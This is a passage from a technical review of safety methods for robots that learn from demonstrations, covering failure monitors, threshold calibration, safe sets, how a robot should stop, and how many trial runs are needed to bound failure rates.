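Another way to widen coverage is to describe states differently, so that a new state looks like one in the demonstrations. In *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024) do this in two stages. They first measure every position from the gripper instead of from the robot's base. Reaching for a cup 10 centimetres ahead of the gripper then looks the same anywhere on the table.

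Next they limit how far away an object can appear to be. If p is its position relative to the gripper and r is a chosen radius, the policy receives

p if |p| < r, and r · p/|p| otherwise

With r = 15 centimetres, a cup 60 centimetres away appears to be 15 centimetres away in the same direction. If all the demonstrations start with the cup 20 to 30 centimetres away, the cup also appears to be 15 centimetres away at the start of each one. The policy can therefore use what it learned from them to move towards the distant cup. Once the cup is within 15 centimetres, the policy receives the true distances, which the demonstrations also cover.

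In three simulated tasks, policies with both changes did at least as well as the others from starting positions outside the demonstrated area, and sometimes much better. The improvement on a real arm was small. Doshi and colleagues trained policies on 200 human demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, then started the block outside the demonstrated area. On average, the policy with ordinary coordinates moved the block 16% of the way to the target, compared with 12% for gripper-centred coordinates alone and 21% for both changes. In the best case, the block ended about 19 centimetres from the target. Each version had one trained policy and 15 runs, so the differences may be due to chance.

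The method needs object positions as numbers, so it can't work directly from camera images. It also assumes that the discarded information doesn't matter, which may be true for the task but not for safety. With the 22.5-centimetre radius used on the real arm, a hand 25 centimetres away looks identical to one a metre away in the same direction, so the policy can't slow down for the closer one. Gripper-centred coordinates can also hide how close the arm is to the edge of the table.

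### Staying inside the demonstrated states

A robot can also try to avoid unfamiliar states instead of learning to act in them. In *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) treat the region the demonstrations cover as safe and everything outside it as forbidden. Their program uses the demonstrated states to learn a function g(s) that is positive inside this region, negative outside and close to zero near the boundary. It learns a separate function for each time step, since a state that is normal at the start of a task may indicate a problem later.

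The robot follows its learned policy as long as

g(s) > k × (size of the planned command)

Otherwise a recovery controller takes over. It makes a small random movement, then takes another small step in the same direction if g has increased, or in the opposite direction if it hasn't. The steps shrink as the robot gets closer to the boundary, so if it can't find a way back, it effectively stops.

If a command of size c moves the state by at most Kc, and g changes by at most L per unit of distance, then setting k = KL ensures that no single command can take the robot over the boundary. The proof assumes that the robot and all objects come to rest after each command, so it does not cover a slipping cup. It also assumes that the learned region contains no unsafe states.

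In a simulated pushing task with forbidden areas, Lee and colleagues found that the controller reduced collisions by 83%. However, the robot completed the task only 65% as often as it did without the controller. Stopping near the boundary prevented collisions about as well but left more runs unfinished, so the recovery movements helped mainly by letting the robot continue.

They also tested the controller on a da Vinci surgical robot that followed a line drawn on gauze. A moving platform shook the gauze during the tests but not during the demonstrations. A run counted as a collision if the tool strayed more than four millimetres from the line. The controller cut collisions from 76% to 12% of runs and raised completed runs from 24% to 52%. In the remaining 36% of runs with the controller, the robot stopped early. The guarantee didn't apply to this test, because the platform could move the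 gauze no matter how small the robot's commands were.

With few demonstrations, the learned region may exclude many safe states, such as a cup in a new place on the table, and the robot will stop more often than it needs to. Unnecessary measurements make this worse. For the pushing task, Lee and colleagues left the joint angles out of the boundary calculation because such extra inputs often greatly increased the amount of data the calculation needed. They also expect the method to struggle with raw camera images, which contain far more numbers than a list of joint angles.

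## Monitors for unfamiliar states

Policies that work from camera images need another way to detect unfamiliar states. Newer systems add a runtime monitor, a separate program that computes a score from the images or the policy's planned commands at every decision. When the score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot can stop, ask a person for help or try to recover. The monitor doesn't correct the policy's errors in unfamiliar states, so it reduces harm only if the alarm comes in time and the robot's response is safer than carrying on.

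### What the score measures

The most direct signal is distance from the demonstrations. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, divide each demonstration image into patches and use a pretrained vision network to describe every patch by a list of numbers, called features. For each patch and each moment of the task, their system, FIDeL, stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature. The distance of a new patch with features x from a stored one is

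distance = √ Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²

Dividing by σ means a feature that varied a lot between demonstrations has to change more to raise the score. FIDeL looks for the best overall match between the new patches and stored patches from any moment of the task, so it still matches a run that is merely slower than the demonstrations.

Disagreement among possible actions is a second signal. Many policies draw on random noise, so they can propose different commands for the same image. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that samples a batch of proposals and calculates their entropy, which measures how widely they scatter over a set of bins. Entropy works better than variance when there are several good ways to act. Suppose five of ten proposals steer around an obstacle at −0.9 and five at +0.9. Their variance is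 0.81 and their entropy is 1 bit. Ten proposals spread evenly from −0.9 to +0.9 have a lower variance, 0.33, but a higher entropy, 3.3 bits. This second policy has no clear plan, and some of its proposals go straight into the obstacle.

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) compares each new plan with the previous one. A policy such as ACT predicts a block of future commands at every decision, so successive blocks largely overlap in time. The score is the mean squared difference between their commands over that overlap. If the cup slips, the plan changes abruptly and the score jumps.

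Both of these signals can stay low when a policy is consistently wrong. When Cowling's arms froze, for example, the policy may have planned to stay still at every decision. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore treats erratic behaviour and stalled progress as separate problems. It detects the first by checking whether successive plans are consistent, and the second by using a vision-language model to monitor the robot.

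Another way to measure disagreement is to train the policy twice. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tune two copies on the same demonstrations in a different order. The copies should agree where the data determine the right action and may differ elsewhere. Each copy builds an action out of random noise in small steps, from s = 0 (noise) to s = 1 (a finished action). If v₁ and v₂ are the directions in which the two copies would move the unfinished action, the score is the average over the steps of

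s/(1 − s) × |v₁ − v₂|²

so differences near the end count most. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that the entropy of one policy's proposals mainly reflects a different kind of uncertainty, the variety of acceptable actions in the data, which further demonstrations would not remove.

The third signal comes from predicting what the camera should see next. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a network on successful demonstrations to learn which images normally follow from the last four images and the next four commands. After the robot carries out those commands, the monitor calculates how unusual the actual image is. This works much better than measuring the distance from a single predicted image, because several outcomes may be normal. With a wrist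 camera and the same network, the measure of unusualness detected 95.6% of failures, compared with 19.7% for the distance from one prediction.

### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking failures

An unfamiliar image doesn't always mean that the policy is failing. Rolland and colleagues' examples include a person walking past in the background and loose screws on the work surface. FIDeL passes such cases to a vision-language model, along with a matching image from the demonstrations, a map of the unusual patches and a description of the task. The model decides whether the change matters. In a soldering task, this filter removed false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) similarly warns that when a vision-language model chooses between a robot's proposed actions, overconfident judgements can make the robot perform worse.

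To avoid false alarms over harmless novelty, FIPER raises an alarm only when two warnings occur together. One warning is based on the entropy of the proposed actions, and the other comes from a novelty detector. The detector compares a fixed random network with a second network trained to copy its outputs on successful runs. The second network copies poorly on unfamiliar images, so the gap between the two outputs measures novelty. With the most sensitive type of threshold, requiring both warnings caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs. Accepting either warning caught practically every failure, but only 5% of successful runs had no alarm.

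Failures can also begin in states that look familiar. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to put a ring over a post while the researchers made its instrument drift sideways. A monitor that assessed each image separately detected none of the 20 failures, whereas one that assessed changes between images detected all 20. When the camera froze on the real robot, each repeated image looked normal by itself. With the wrist camera, the single-image monitor detected one of ten cases and the image-change monitor detected nine. Huang and colleagues point out that a simple dedicated check would be enough to detect a frozen camera.

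### Setting the threshold

A common way to choose the threshold is conformal calibration, which needs only successful runs, so nobody has to make the robot fail on purpose. The engineer runs the policy until it has succeeded N times, notes the highest score in each successful run and sorts these peaks from smallest to largest. The threshold is the peak at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

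where α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. With 50 successful runs and a 5% target, k is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49. The threshold is therefore the 49th smallest peak.

If the next successful run is under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. With the 48th peak as the threshold, the probability would be 5.9%, which is above the 5% target. Meeting that target requires at least 19 successful runs. Huang and colleagues used exactly 19 for each task, so their threshold was the highest peak.

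The 3.9% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the engineer might have recorded. A particular set may happen to contain low peaks, which makes the threshold too strict. The robot's actual false-alarm rate has a 28% chance of being above 5% and a 3% chance of being above 10%.

The calculation does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that gave every run a random score would have the same guarantee but would catch only 3.9% of failures. Römer and colleagues note that FIPER has this limitation because a guarantee about failures would require data from failed runs, which the method is designed to avoid collecting. Even with such data, the guarantee would cover only failures similar to the recorded ones.

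The guarantee from calibration also depends on whether it counts whole runs or single frames. Zheng and colleagues pool the scores from every frame of ten successful runs and set the threshold so that 0.1% of frames may exceed it. A run has hundreds of frames, so the chance of at least one false alarm during a run can be far higher than 0.1%. When they allowed 5% of frames instead, their monitor did hardly better than guessing. They observed few false alarms in their experiments, but the calibration doesn't guarantee a low rate for whole runs.

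### What happens when conditions change

The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. If the cup robot's engineer calibrates the monitor in a bright kitchen and the owner later dims the lights, scores may rise in every run, including those where the cup reaches the shelf safely, and false alarms may become common. If scores fall instead, the monitor may miss more failures.

FIPER's average false-alarm rate was above its target in tests. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%. With the two types of threshold that their proof covers, 13% and 16% of successful runs set off an alarm. The researchers had deliberately changed the conditions in many of the test runs, for example by using blocks of a different size or putting a rope in a new position. They also trained the novelty detector on the same runs they used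 for calibration, which the proof doesn't allow, so the change in conditions may not explain the whole excess.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a monitor for such changes by adding runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. The monitor uses the policy's internal activations and is trained on both successful and failed runs. ROC-AUC measures how well its scores separate the two. On a real arm under changed conditions, the extra runs raised ROC-AUC from 0.26 to 0.38 for the vision-language-action model π0, and from 0.55 to 0.67 for a related model, π0-FAST. They also raised F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1, from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST.

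However, a monitor that raises an alarm on every run would have had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.77, because most runs failed and F1 does not count successful runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone. The experiment shows that more varied calibration runs help, but for π0 the improved monitor was still a poor guide to when the robot should stop.

### Detection rates and warning times

The table compares monitors calibrated only on successful runs. Detection is the share of failed runs that set off an alarm, and false alarms are the share of successful runs that did.

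| Monitor | Tasks | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, constant threshold, Römer and colleagues | Three simulated, two real | 59% | 13% |
| FIPER, threshold that varies during the run | Same | 91% | 35% |
| Successive plans, Zheng and colleagues | Six real | 92% | 2% |
| Two copies of the policy, Römer and colleagues | Simulated and real | About 63% | 19% |
| Next image, wrist camera, Huang and colleagues | Two simulated, two real | 95.6% | 2.5% |
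| Next image, fixed camera | Same | 46.2% | 0% |

The tasks and failures differ too much to rank the methods fairly. FIPER's varying threshold has no guarantee, and Römer and colleagues selected it because it gave the best overall results in the same tests. Zheng and colleagues' monitor did worse than its average on towel folding, where it caught only half of the failures. Cloth moves unpredictably, so the policy often revises its plan even when nothing is wrong.

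Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on 320 failed and 80 successful runs in which a surgical robot picked up needles, put rings over posts, pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a small tube. The researchers caused 230 of the failures, for example by opening the gripper or moving the tissue. With the wrist camera, the monitor caught 98.7% of these failures but 87.8% of the 90 that the policy produced by itself. The second figure is a better guide to performance in actual use, although an operating room would add changes that neither group includes. Camera position mattered even more than whether the failure was induced, since a fixed camera often didn't capture what happened at the tip of the instrument.

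The alarms also have to come early enough. With a varying threshold, FIPER gave its first warning after 30% of the maximum run length on average. This is measured from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how long before the failure the warning came. Huang and colleagues measured the delay from when human annotators judged that the failure had begun. It averaged 0.98 seconds with the wrist camera, ranging from 0.07 seconds for simulated blood on the lens to 3.44 seconds for a needle that started in an unfamiliar place.

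In 0.98 seconds, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 49 centimetres, and a cup dropped from one metre lands in less than half that time. A monitor this slow may stop a bad grasp from turning into a spill, but it can't be relied on to prevent a collision or a drop.

The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. If 2% of runs fail, about 44% of the surgical monitor's alarms are real at the rates it achieved with the wrist camera. With a detection rate of 91% and false alarms in 35% of successful runs, only about 5% are real. A person who has to check about 19 false alarms for every real one may well start to ignore them all.

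### Stopping, asking and retraining

In November 2026, the Technical University of Munich announced a robot that stops and waits for a person when it is unsure how to proceed. A researcher then works through the movement with the robot, and the team retrains the policy on these cases, according to *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a release on the German science news service idw. Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig lead the work. Two of their group's 2026 papers appear to describe its main parts: the comparison between two copies of a policy, and a method for learning new tasks without losing old ones.

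In the first paper, the disagreement between the copies also determines which demonstrations to collect. The program prioritises tasks with high average disagreement and, within each, selects the starting scene with the highest score for the next demonstration. Römer and colleagues tested this on three real tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations, average success was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative selection method. The alternatives needed at least 30 more demonstrations to reach the same success rates, if they reached them at all. This is consistent with the release's figure of up to 20% less training.

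The program chose these demonstrations from the first image, before the robot moved. The experiment shows that disagreement can be used to find scenes the policy handles badly, but it didn't test the full cycle of stopping halfway, getting help and learning from it. The evidence for learning in the middle of a run comes mainly from the experiments with human takeovers.

*CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the damage that retraining can do to old skills. It freezes the policy and adds small modules, called adapters, for each new task. Other small networks learn to reconstruct the policy's internal features on each task, and the robot uses the adapter linked to the network with the smallest reconstruction error. After learning five real tasks one after another, the robot succeeded in 64% of runs on average, compared with 40% for a policy that replayed old data while learning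 new tasks. Each figure comes from ten runs per task.

This method always selects an adapter, even if every reconstruction is poor. In an unfamiliar state, the robot would use the least bad match, so it needs a separate monitor to make it stop.

Retraining also undermines the calibration, because a changed policy produces different scores. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that acts alone when its predicted uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise asks an expert. The paper proves that its limit on the risk of failure still holds as the robot's memory grows, as long as someone recalibrates the threshold on new runs after every update. The cup robot might therefore need another 50 successful runs each time it learns something.

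The published tests measured task success and failure rather than injuries or dangerous contact, and the monitor with two copies missed roughly 37% of failures. The tests therefore don't establish the release's claim that the Munich robot can keep learning without putting people at risk.

### Going back to an earlier state

A robot may be able to recover without waiting for a person. In Zheng and colleagues' system, a vision-language model first marks checkpoints in the demonstration videos, such as the moment just after the gripper has closed on an object. During a run, the robot records the last checkpoint it passed. After an alarm, it moves its joints back to their positions at that checkpoint, discards its old plan and tries again.

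Over six tasks with 20 runs each, this raised the average success rate from 67% to 80%. In a harder test, a person disturbed every run until part of the task had visibly failed, for example by reopening a drawer. There, the same method raised the success rate from 18% to 77%. When the robot backed up only until its score returned to normal, it succeeded in 21% of the disturbed runs. A normal score therefore doesn't show that the robot has reached a good place to restart.

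The arm returns in a direct line, which was safe in these tests because nothing stood in the way. In a cluttered kitchen, the recovery movement could knock over a glass or hit somebody. Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing the arm's recent path or using a motion planner in such places. Their method doesn't yet check the scene before the robot moves, which they leave to future work. As with Zhu and colleagues' marker, moving the robot back doesn't restore the objects.

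### Keeping a safe way out

A monitor that reacts to unfamiliar states may raise an alarm too late to avoid harm. Control engineers instead calculate a safe set, meaning the states from which the robot can avoid harm indefinitely with the right commands.

The calculation starts with every state that isn't itself harmful. It removes any state from which all available commands lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until no more states need removing. During a run, the robot carries out the policy's command if the next state will still be in the set. Otherwise, a backup controller chooses a command that keeps the robot in the set.

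A gripper moving towards a wall at speed v, with a maximum braking rate b of 2 metres per second squared, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At half a metre per second, that distance is 6.25 centimetres. If the gripper is 5 centimetres from the wall at that speed, its state is outside the safe set, although it hasn't touched anything yet. If the robot makes 20 decisions per second, it travels another 2.5 centimetres before it can change its command. The backup controller must therefore start braking at the last decision before the distance falls below 8.75 centimetres.

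This rule doesn't depend on whether the demonstrations included the state. It lets the policy enter a completely unfamiliar state if the gripper can still stop in time, and it blocks a demonstrated movement that leaves too little room to stop. Lee and colleagues' boundary, by contrast, encloses only the demonstrated region.

The guarantee holds only if the run starts inside the set and the model predicts the robot's movement correctly, or at least with bounded error. The sensors must also measure distance and speed accurately enough, and someone must specify which states are harmful. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the gripper hits the wall even though the calculations were correct.

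People make the problem harder because they move. A hand approaching at one metre per second covers 30 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds the gripper needs to react and stop. The robot would have to start braking when the hand is about 39 centimetres away. This distance ensures that the robot stops before contact only if the hand moves no faster than assumed, and the hand could still hit the stationary gripper afterwards.

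Calculating the set exactly is also impractical for a whole arm. Adding six joint speeds to the earlier grid of joint angles and cup positions raises the number of cells from 100 million to 100 trillion. Engineers therefore simplify the model, which usually makes the set more cautious or the guarantee narrower. For example, a set calculated only from the arm's movement would keep the arm from hitting the wall but would not account for a cup slipping out of the gripper.

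### When stopping is dangerous

In the example with the wall, braking is a good backup because a motionless gripper harms nobody. But a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall on someone. An arm that stops while pressing somebody's hand against the table keeps pressing unless its controller also reduces the force. If an arm stops while holding a pan over a lit stove, the danger grows while it waits for help.

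A robot can also stop in different ways. Cutting the power can make an arm drop what it holds, or sink under its own weight if it has no brakes. Holding its position keeps the object from falling but may keep a person trapped. If a surgical robot stops with its instrument in tissue, the instrument may need to release its grip before anyone can safely withdraw it, and the right order of steps depends on what the instrument is holding.

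The choice depends on the expected harm of continuing and of each available response. Suppose that after an alarm there is a 44% chance that the run is failing, and that continuing a failing run causes 10 units of harm on average. The expected harm of continuing is then 4.4 units. Stopping with an empty gripper over a table might cause 1 unit, which makes it better than continuing, but stopping with a hot pan over a child might cause 8. Lowering the pan onto a clear surface might cause less harm than either stopping or continuing.

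The robot can make this choice only if somebody has worked out a safe response for each stage of the task. A policy trained on 50 successful demonstrations may have no example of putting the pan down halfway, so this movement needs its own demonstrations or a separate controller. It also needs to be tested from the states in which alarms are likely.

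## Release trials, statistical guarantees and records of use

Before deploying the cup robot in someone's kitchen, its developer can run the finished system, with its monitor and backup responses switched on, and count the runs that cause harm. Unlike a test on held-out recordings, this count includes the effects of policy-induced shift. The developer doesn't need to know how errors grow or which states the demonstrations left out. But the count applies only to the conditions of the trial, and ruling out rare harm takes very many runs.

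The developer has to decide before the trial what counts as a failure. A safety trial can count only harmful events, such as a broken cup or contact above a force limit. Many policies would fail even this kind of trial, since 9.5% of the runs in Cowling's scaling study ended in a collision.

### How many runs a trial needs

Let p be the chance that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 4.8%. After 59 clean runs, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, because a worse policy would get through less than 5% of the time. In general, the limit after n clean runs is

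1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 13.9% for 20 runs and 5.8% for 50. Published limits can differ slightly because of the convention used. Gao and colleagues give a success rate of at least 83.2% after 20 successes in 20 trials, which allows a failure rate of 16.8%, because their interval also reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.

Any failure during the trial raises the number of runs needed. At 95% confidence, the numbers are:

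| Limit on the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives about 45 clean runs for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.

At 17 seconds per run, 2,995 cup placements take about 14 hours, plus the time to put the cup back. Bounding the failure rate at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, or 59 days of continuous running. That is far fewer than the 14 million demonstrations that Foster and colleagues' bound would require for a margin of the same size.

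The policy also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, it gets through 299 runs without a failure only 74% of the time. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), for example, robot skills had to pass an exam of 100 episodes with at least 95 successes and no safety aborts, which include the arm leaving its workspace. Twelve candidates had enough successes, but five of them failed because they had one to four aborts. The four candidates closest to the pass mark then ran on 300 more layouts. All four succeeded in 96% or 97% of these, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%. According to the paper, one of the rejections was probably bad luck. The exam can also wrongly pass a skill, since one that aborts in 1% of episodes passes 37% of the time.

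Repeating a trial until the policy passes invalidates the trial's statistical guarantee. A policy with a 5% failure rate has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-run trial once, but a 63% chance of passing at least one of 20 such trials. The same problem arises if the developer makes small changes to the policy after each failed trial without improving it.

Sequential tests let the developer check the results after every run and stop early without this problem. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that its method needs up to 70% fewer runs than standard methods to compare two policies, partly because it scores progress on the task as well as success. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a comparison in which establishing a difference between policies took 80 runs using successes and failures but only 18 using graded scores. For a safety limit, the developer can use sequential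 tests to reject a bad policy early but not to approve a good one sooner, because any rule that approves a policy after 58 runs without a failure would also approve a policy with a 5% failure rate slightly more than 5% of the time.

### Runs that depend on each other

The table assumes independent runs. When a robot puts away ten cups in a row, the placements aren't independent, because a cup left at the edge of the shelf makes the next placement harder. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory tasks, doesn't reset the scene between jobs and warns that counting each job as a separate observation would make the results look more certain than they are. The whole sequence of jobs should count as one run unless the analysis accounts for the dependence between them.

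Runs with the same object can also be dependent. Suppose the developer tests ten cups six times each and sees no failures. If the shape of the cup alone determines whether the grip works, the 60 runs provide only ten independent observations. They then support a limit of 26% on the share of new cups that cause a failure, compared with 4.9% for 60 independent runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* therefore counts objects instead of runs when a policy must handle unseen objects. A policy for unseen homes likewise needs trials in many homes.

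Few trials have done this. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results from Figure, a Californian company whose humanoid robots were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Even success in all 30 homes would not rule out failure in nearly 10% of homes.

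### Trials under the wrong conditions

Suppose the trial takes place in a laboratory and the robot then works in a kitchen. Let x stand for everything about a run that the policy doesn't control, including the cup, the light and whether a dog walks in. P(x) is the probability of these conditions in the trial, Q(x) their probability in use, and f(x) the chance that the policy fails under them. Then

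failure rate in use − failure rate in the trial = Σₓ (Q(x) − P(x)) · f(x)

The sum is largest if the policy always fails under conditions that are more common in use and never fails under the others. It then equals the total of Q(x) − P(x) over those more common conditions, which is the total variation distance δ between P and Q. A shift of size δ can therefore raise the failure rate by as much as δ.

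If a dog walks in during 5% of runs in the kitchen but never in the laboratory, and nothing else differs, δ is 0.05. After 2,995 laboratory runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% in the laboratory and 5.1% in the kitchen. More laboratory runs can lower the 0.1% but not the 5 percentage points added by δ. Expected harm per run is higher in the kitchen by at most δ times the greatest harm a run can cause.

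Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, measured how much test conditions can affect a policy's success rate. They trained a Diffusion Policy to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. The policy succeeded in 4 of 50 test runs with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 with objects of other colours instead.

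From each count, Vincent and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the success rate at 95% confidence. The bound is the lowest rate at which that many successes, or more, would still be reasonably likely. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count makes the bound slightly tighter than the usual one. The bounds were 3.5% with the red object and 64.1% without it, so a user who needs a success rate of 60% could release the policy for use without the red object but not with it.

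These bounds hold only for the setting they came from. If a second red object appears in a tenth of runs in use but never in the trial, δ is 0.1 and the failure rate could rise by up to 10 percentage points. With the success rates observed here, it would rise by about 7. The developer can calculate this only after thinking of red objects and testing the policy with them. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues found that changing an object's colour made policies much worse at some tasks and made little difference to others, with no obvious pattern.

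Their bounds also assume that conditions don't change during the trial. For example, a series of runs that continues past sunset mixes results from daylight and artificial light. To avoid such problems, Vincent and colleagues recommend fixing the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run.

### Guarantees for environments the robot has not seen

PAC-Bayes theory uses results from the training environments to give a guarantee for new environments, without a separate trial. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means the result is close to the truth with high probability. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) was the first paper to apply the theory to robots that learn by imitation and act on camera images.

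Their method has two stages. In the first, a network learns by behaviour cloning to turn an image and a short list of random numbers into an action. Each list gives a different policy, which might, for example, grip a mug at a different point on its rim. The distribution from which the program draws these lists is the prior, P₀. In the second stage, the robot practises in N new environments and receives a cost between 0 and 1 for each run. The program then shifts the distribution towards lists with low costs. The result is the posterior, P. With 99% confidence,

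average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N environments + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + log(200√N)) / (2N)]

A posterior far from the prior, as measured by the KL divergence, may have adapted to peculiarities of the N practice environments, so the bound on its cost in new environments is higher. Even if the posterior equals the prior, the square-root term adds 9 percentage points to the bound with 500 environments and 27 with 50. Ren and colleagues used a slightly tighter version of the bound in their experiments.

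For the mugs, they gave 300 demonstrated grasps across 60 simulated environments, which took about an hour. Cloning alone succeeded in 83.3% of new simulated environments. The results after practice were:

| Task | Practice environments | Guaranteed success | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a mug | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing a box, easier version | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80%, 87%, 93% |
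| Pushing a box, harder version | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80%, 80%, 80% |

Each success rate for the real arm comes from trials with 25 mugs or 15 boxes. In the easier pushing task, two of the three rates fell below the guarantee. Ren and colleagues suspect that the real camera's depth images and small differences in physics caused the shortfalls. Chance could also explain them, because a policy with exactly the guaranteed success rate would succeed with 12 or fewer of 15 boxes about 23% of the time.

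Strictly, the guarantee doesn't apply to the real arm, because it assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the practice environments, which were all simulated. The demonstrations can come from a different distribution, since they determine only the prior. The method therefore suits a robot with few demonstrations, provided it can practise safely in hundreds of other environments.

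Conformal calibration of a monitor relies on a similar assumption about new runs, while a value-at-risk bound on an inferred reward also needs a correct model of the demonstrator. None of these guarantees covers a change that nobody has sampled or modelled. Like the bounds for cloning, the PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average loss, so a policy with a low bound can still cause rare, severe harm.

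### Using simulation to reduce the number of real trials

Simulated runs are cheap but biased, and real runs are expensive but correct. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two by running some tests in both. One version of their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired tests

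Suppose the average score is 0.80 in simulation, and 60 paired tests average 0.70 in reality and 0.78 in simulation. The correction is 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08, so the estimate is 0.72. The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, but it is narrower than an interval from real tests alone only if the simulator's errors vary less than the real scores do.

Badithela and colleagues first tested a Diffusion Policy that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and then had to handle other objects. With 60 real objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% interval was 16 percentage points wide, compared with 18.7 for the real objects alone. Getting the same precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more real tests. For a version of π0 trained on seven objects, simulation reduced the number of real tests needed by about 20%. When the hardest starting position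 was left out, simulated scores no longer predicted real ones (the correlation was −0.05), and simulation did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

Extra simulated runs soon stop helping, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real tests. An interval 16 points wide is useful for measuring average performance, but too wide to tell whether harm occurs in 1% of runs or 0.1%.

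Other methods predict the effect of a specific change before anyone tries it on the robot. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to edit photographs of the robot's workspace, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person. It then scores how unusual each edited image is by comparing the policy's internal features for that image with those for normal images. It sets a threshold so that the share of normal images scoring below it matches the policy's normal success rate. The predicted success rate after the change is the share of edited images that score below the same threshold.

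The predictions were checked in more than 500 real runs under twelve changes in conditions. On average, the predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce success more than having a person stand nearby. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, even though the policy had learned from over 3,000 demonstrations. Success stayed roughly constant with the person there.

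The predictions also showed where more data would help. After Majumdar and colleagues added demonstrations from the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst, the success rate in those conditions rose to between two and seven times its earlier level. It also rose in conditions where they had collected no new data.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) simulates whole runs with a video generator. The generator predicts what the robot's four cameras would see after each movement, and the policy responds to the predicted images. In a comparison with more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator ranked eight policies accurately. For the best policy, it also correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would affect performance least and an unfamiliar target object most, with a new background in between. But it underestimated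 the success rates.

The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour in scenes with hazards such as knives or a person nearby, and reproduced some of what it found on a real robot. Simulation can reveal failures that would be dangerous to look for on hardware. Finding no failures would be weak evidence of safety, because the generator may get the contact between objects wrong and its runs lasted only eight seconds. *RoboWorld* (2026) warns that errors in such generators can compound over long runs and bias the scores, so the simulated world can drift from the real one just as a cloned policy drifts from the demonstrator.

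### What records of use can show

Records from deployed robots cover the actual conditions of use, including changes that nobody thought to test. Demonstration videos can't replace these records because, as Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. Even a policy that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

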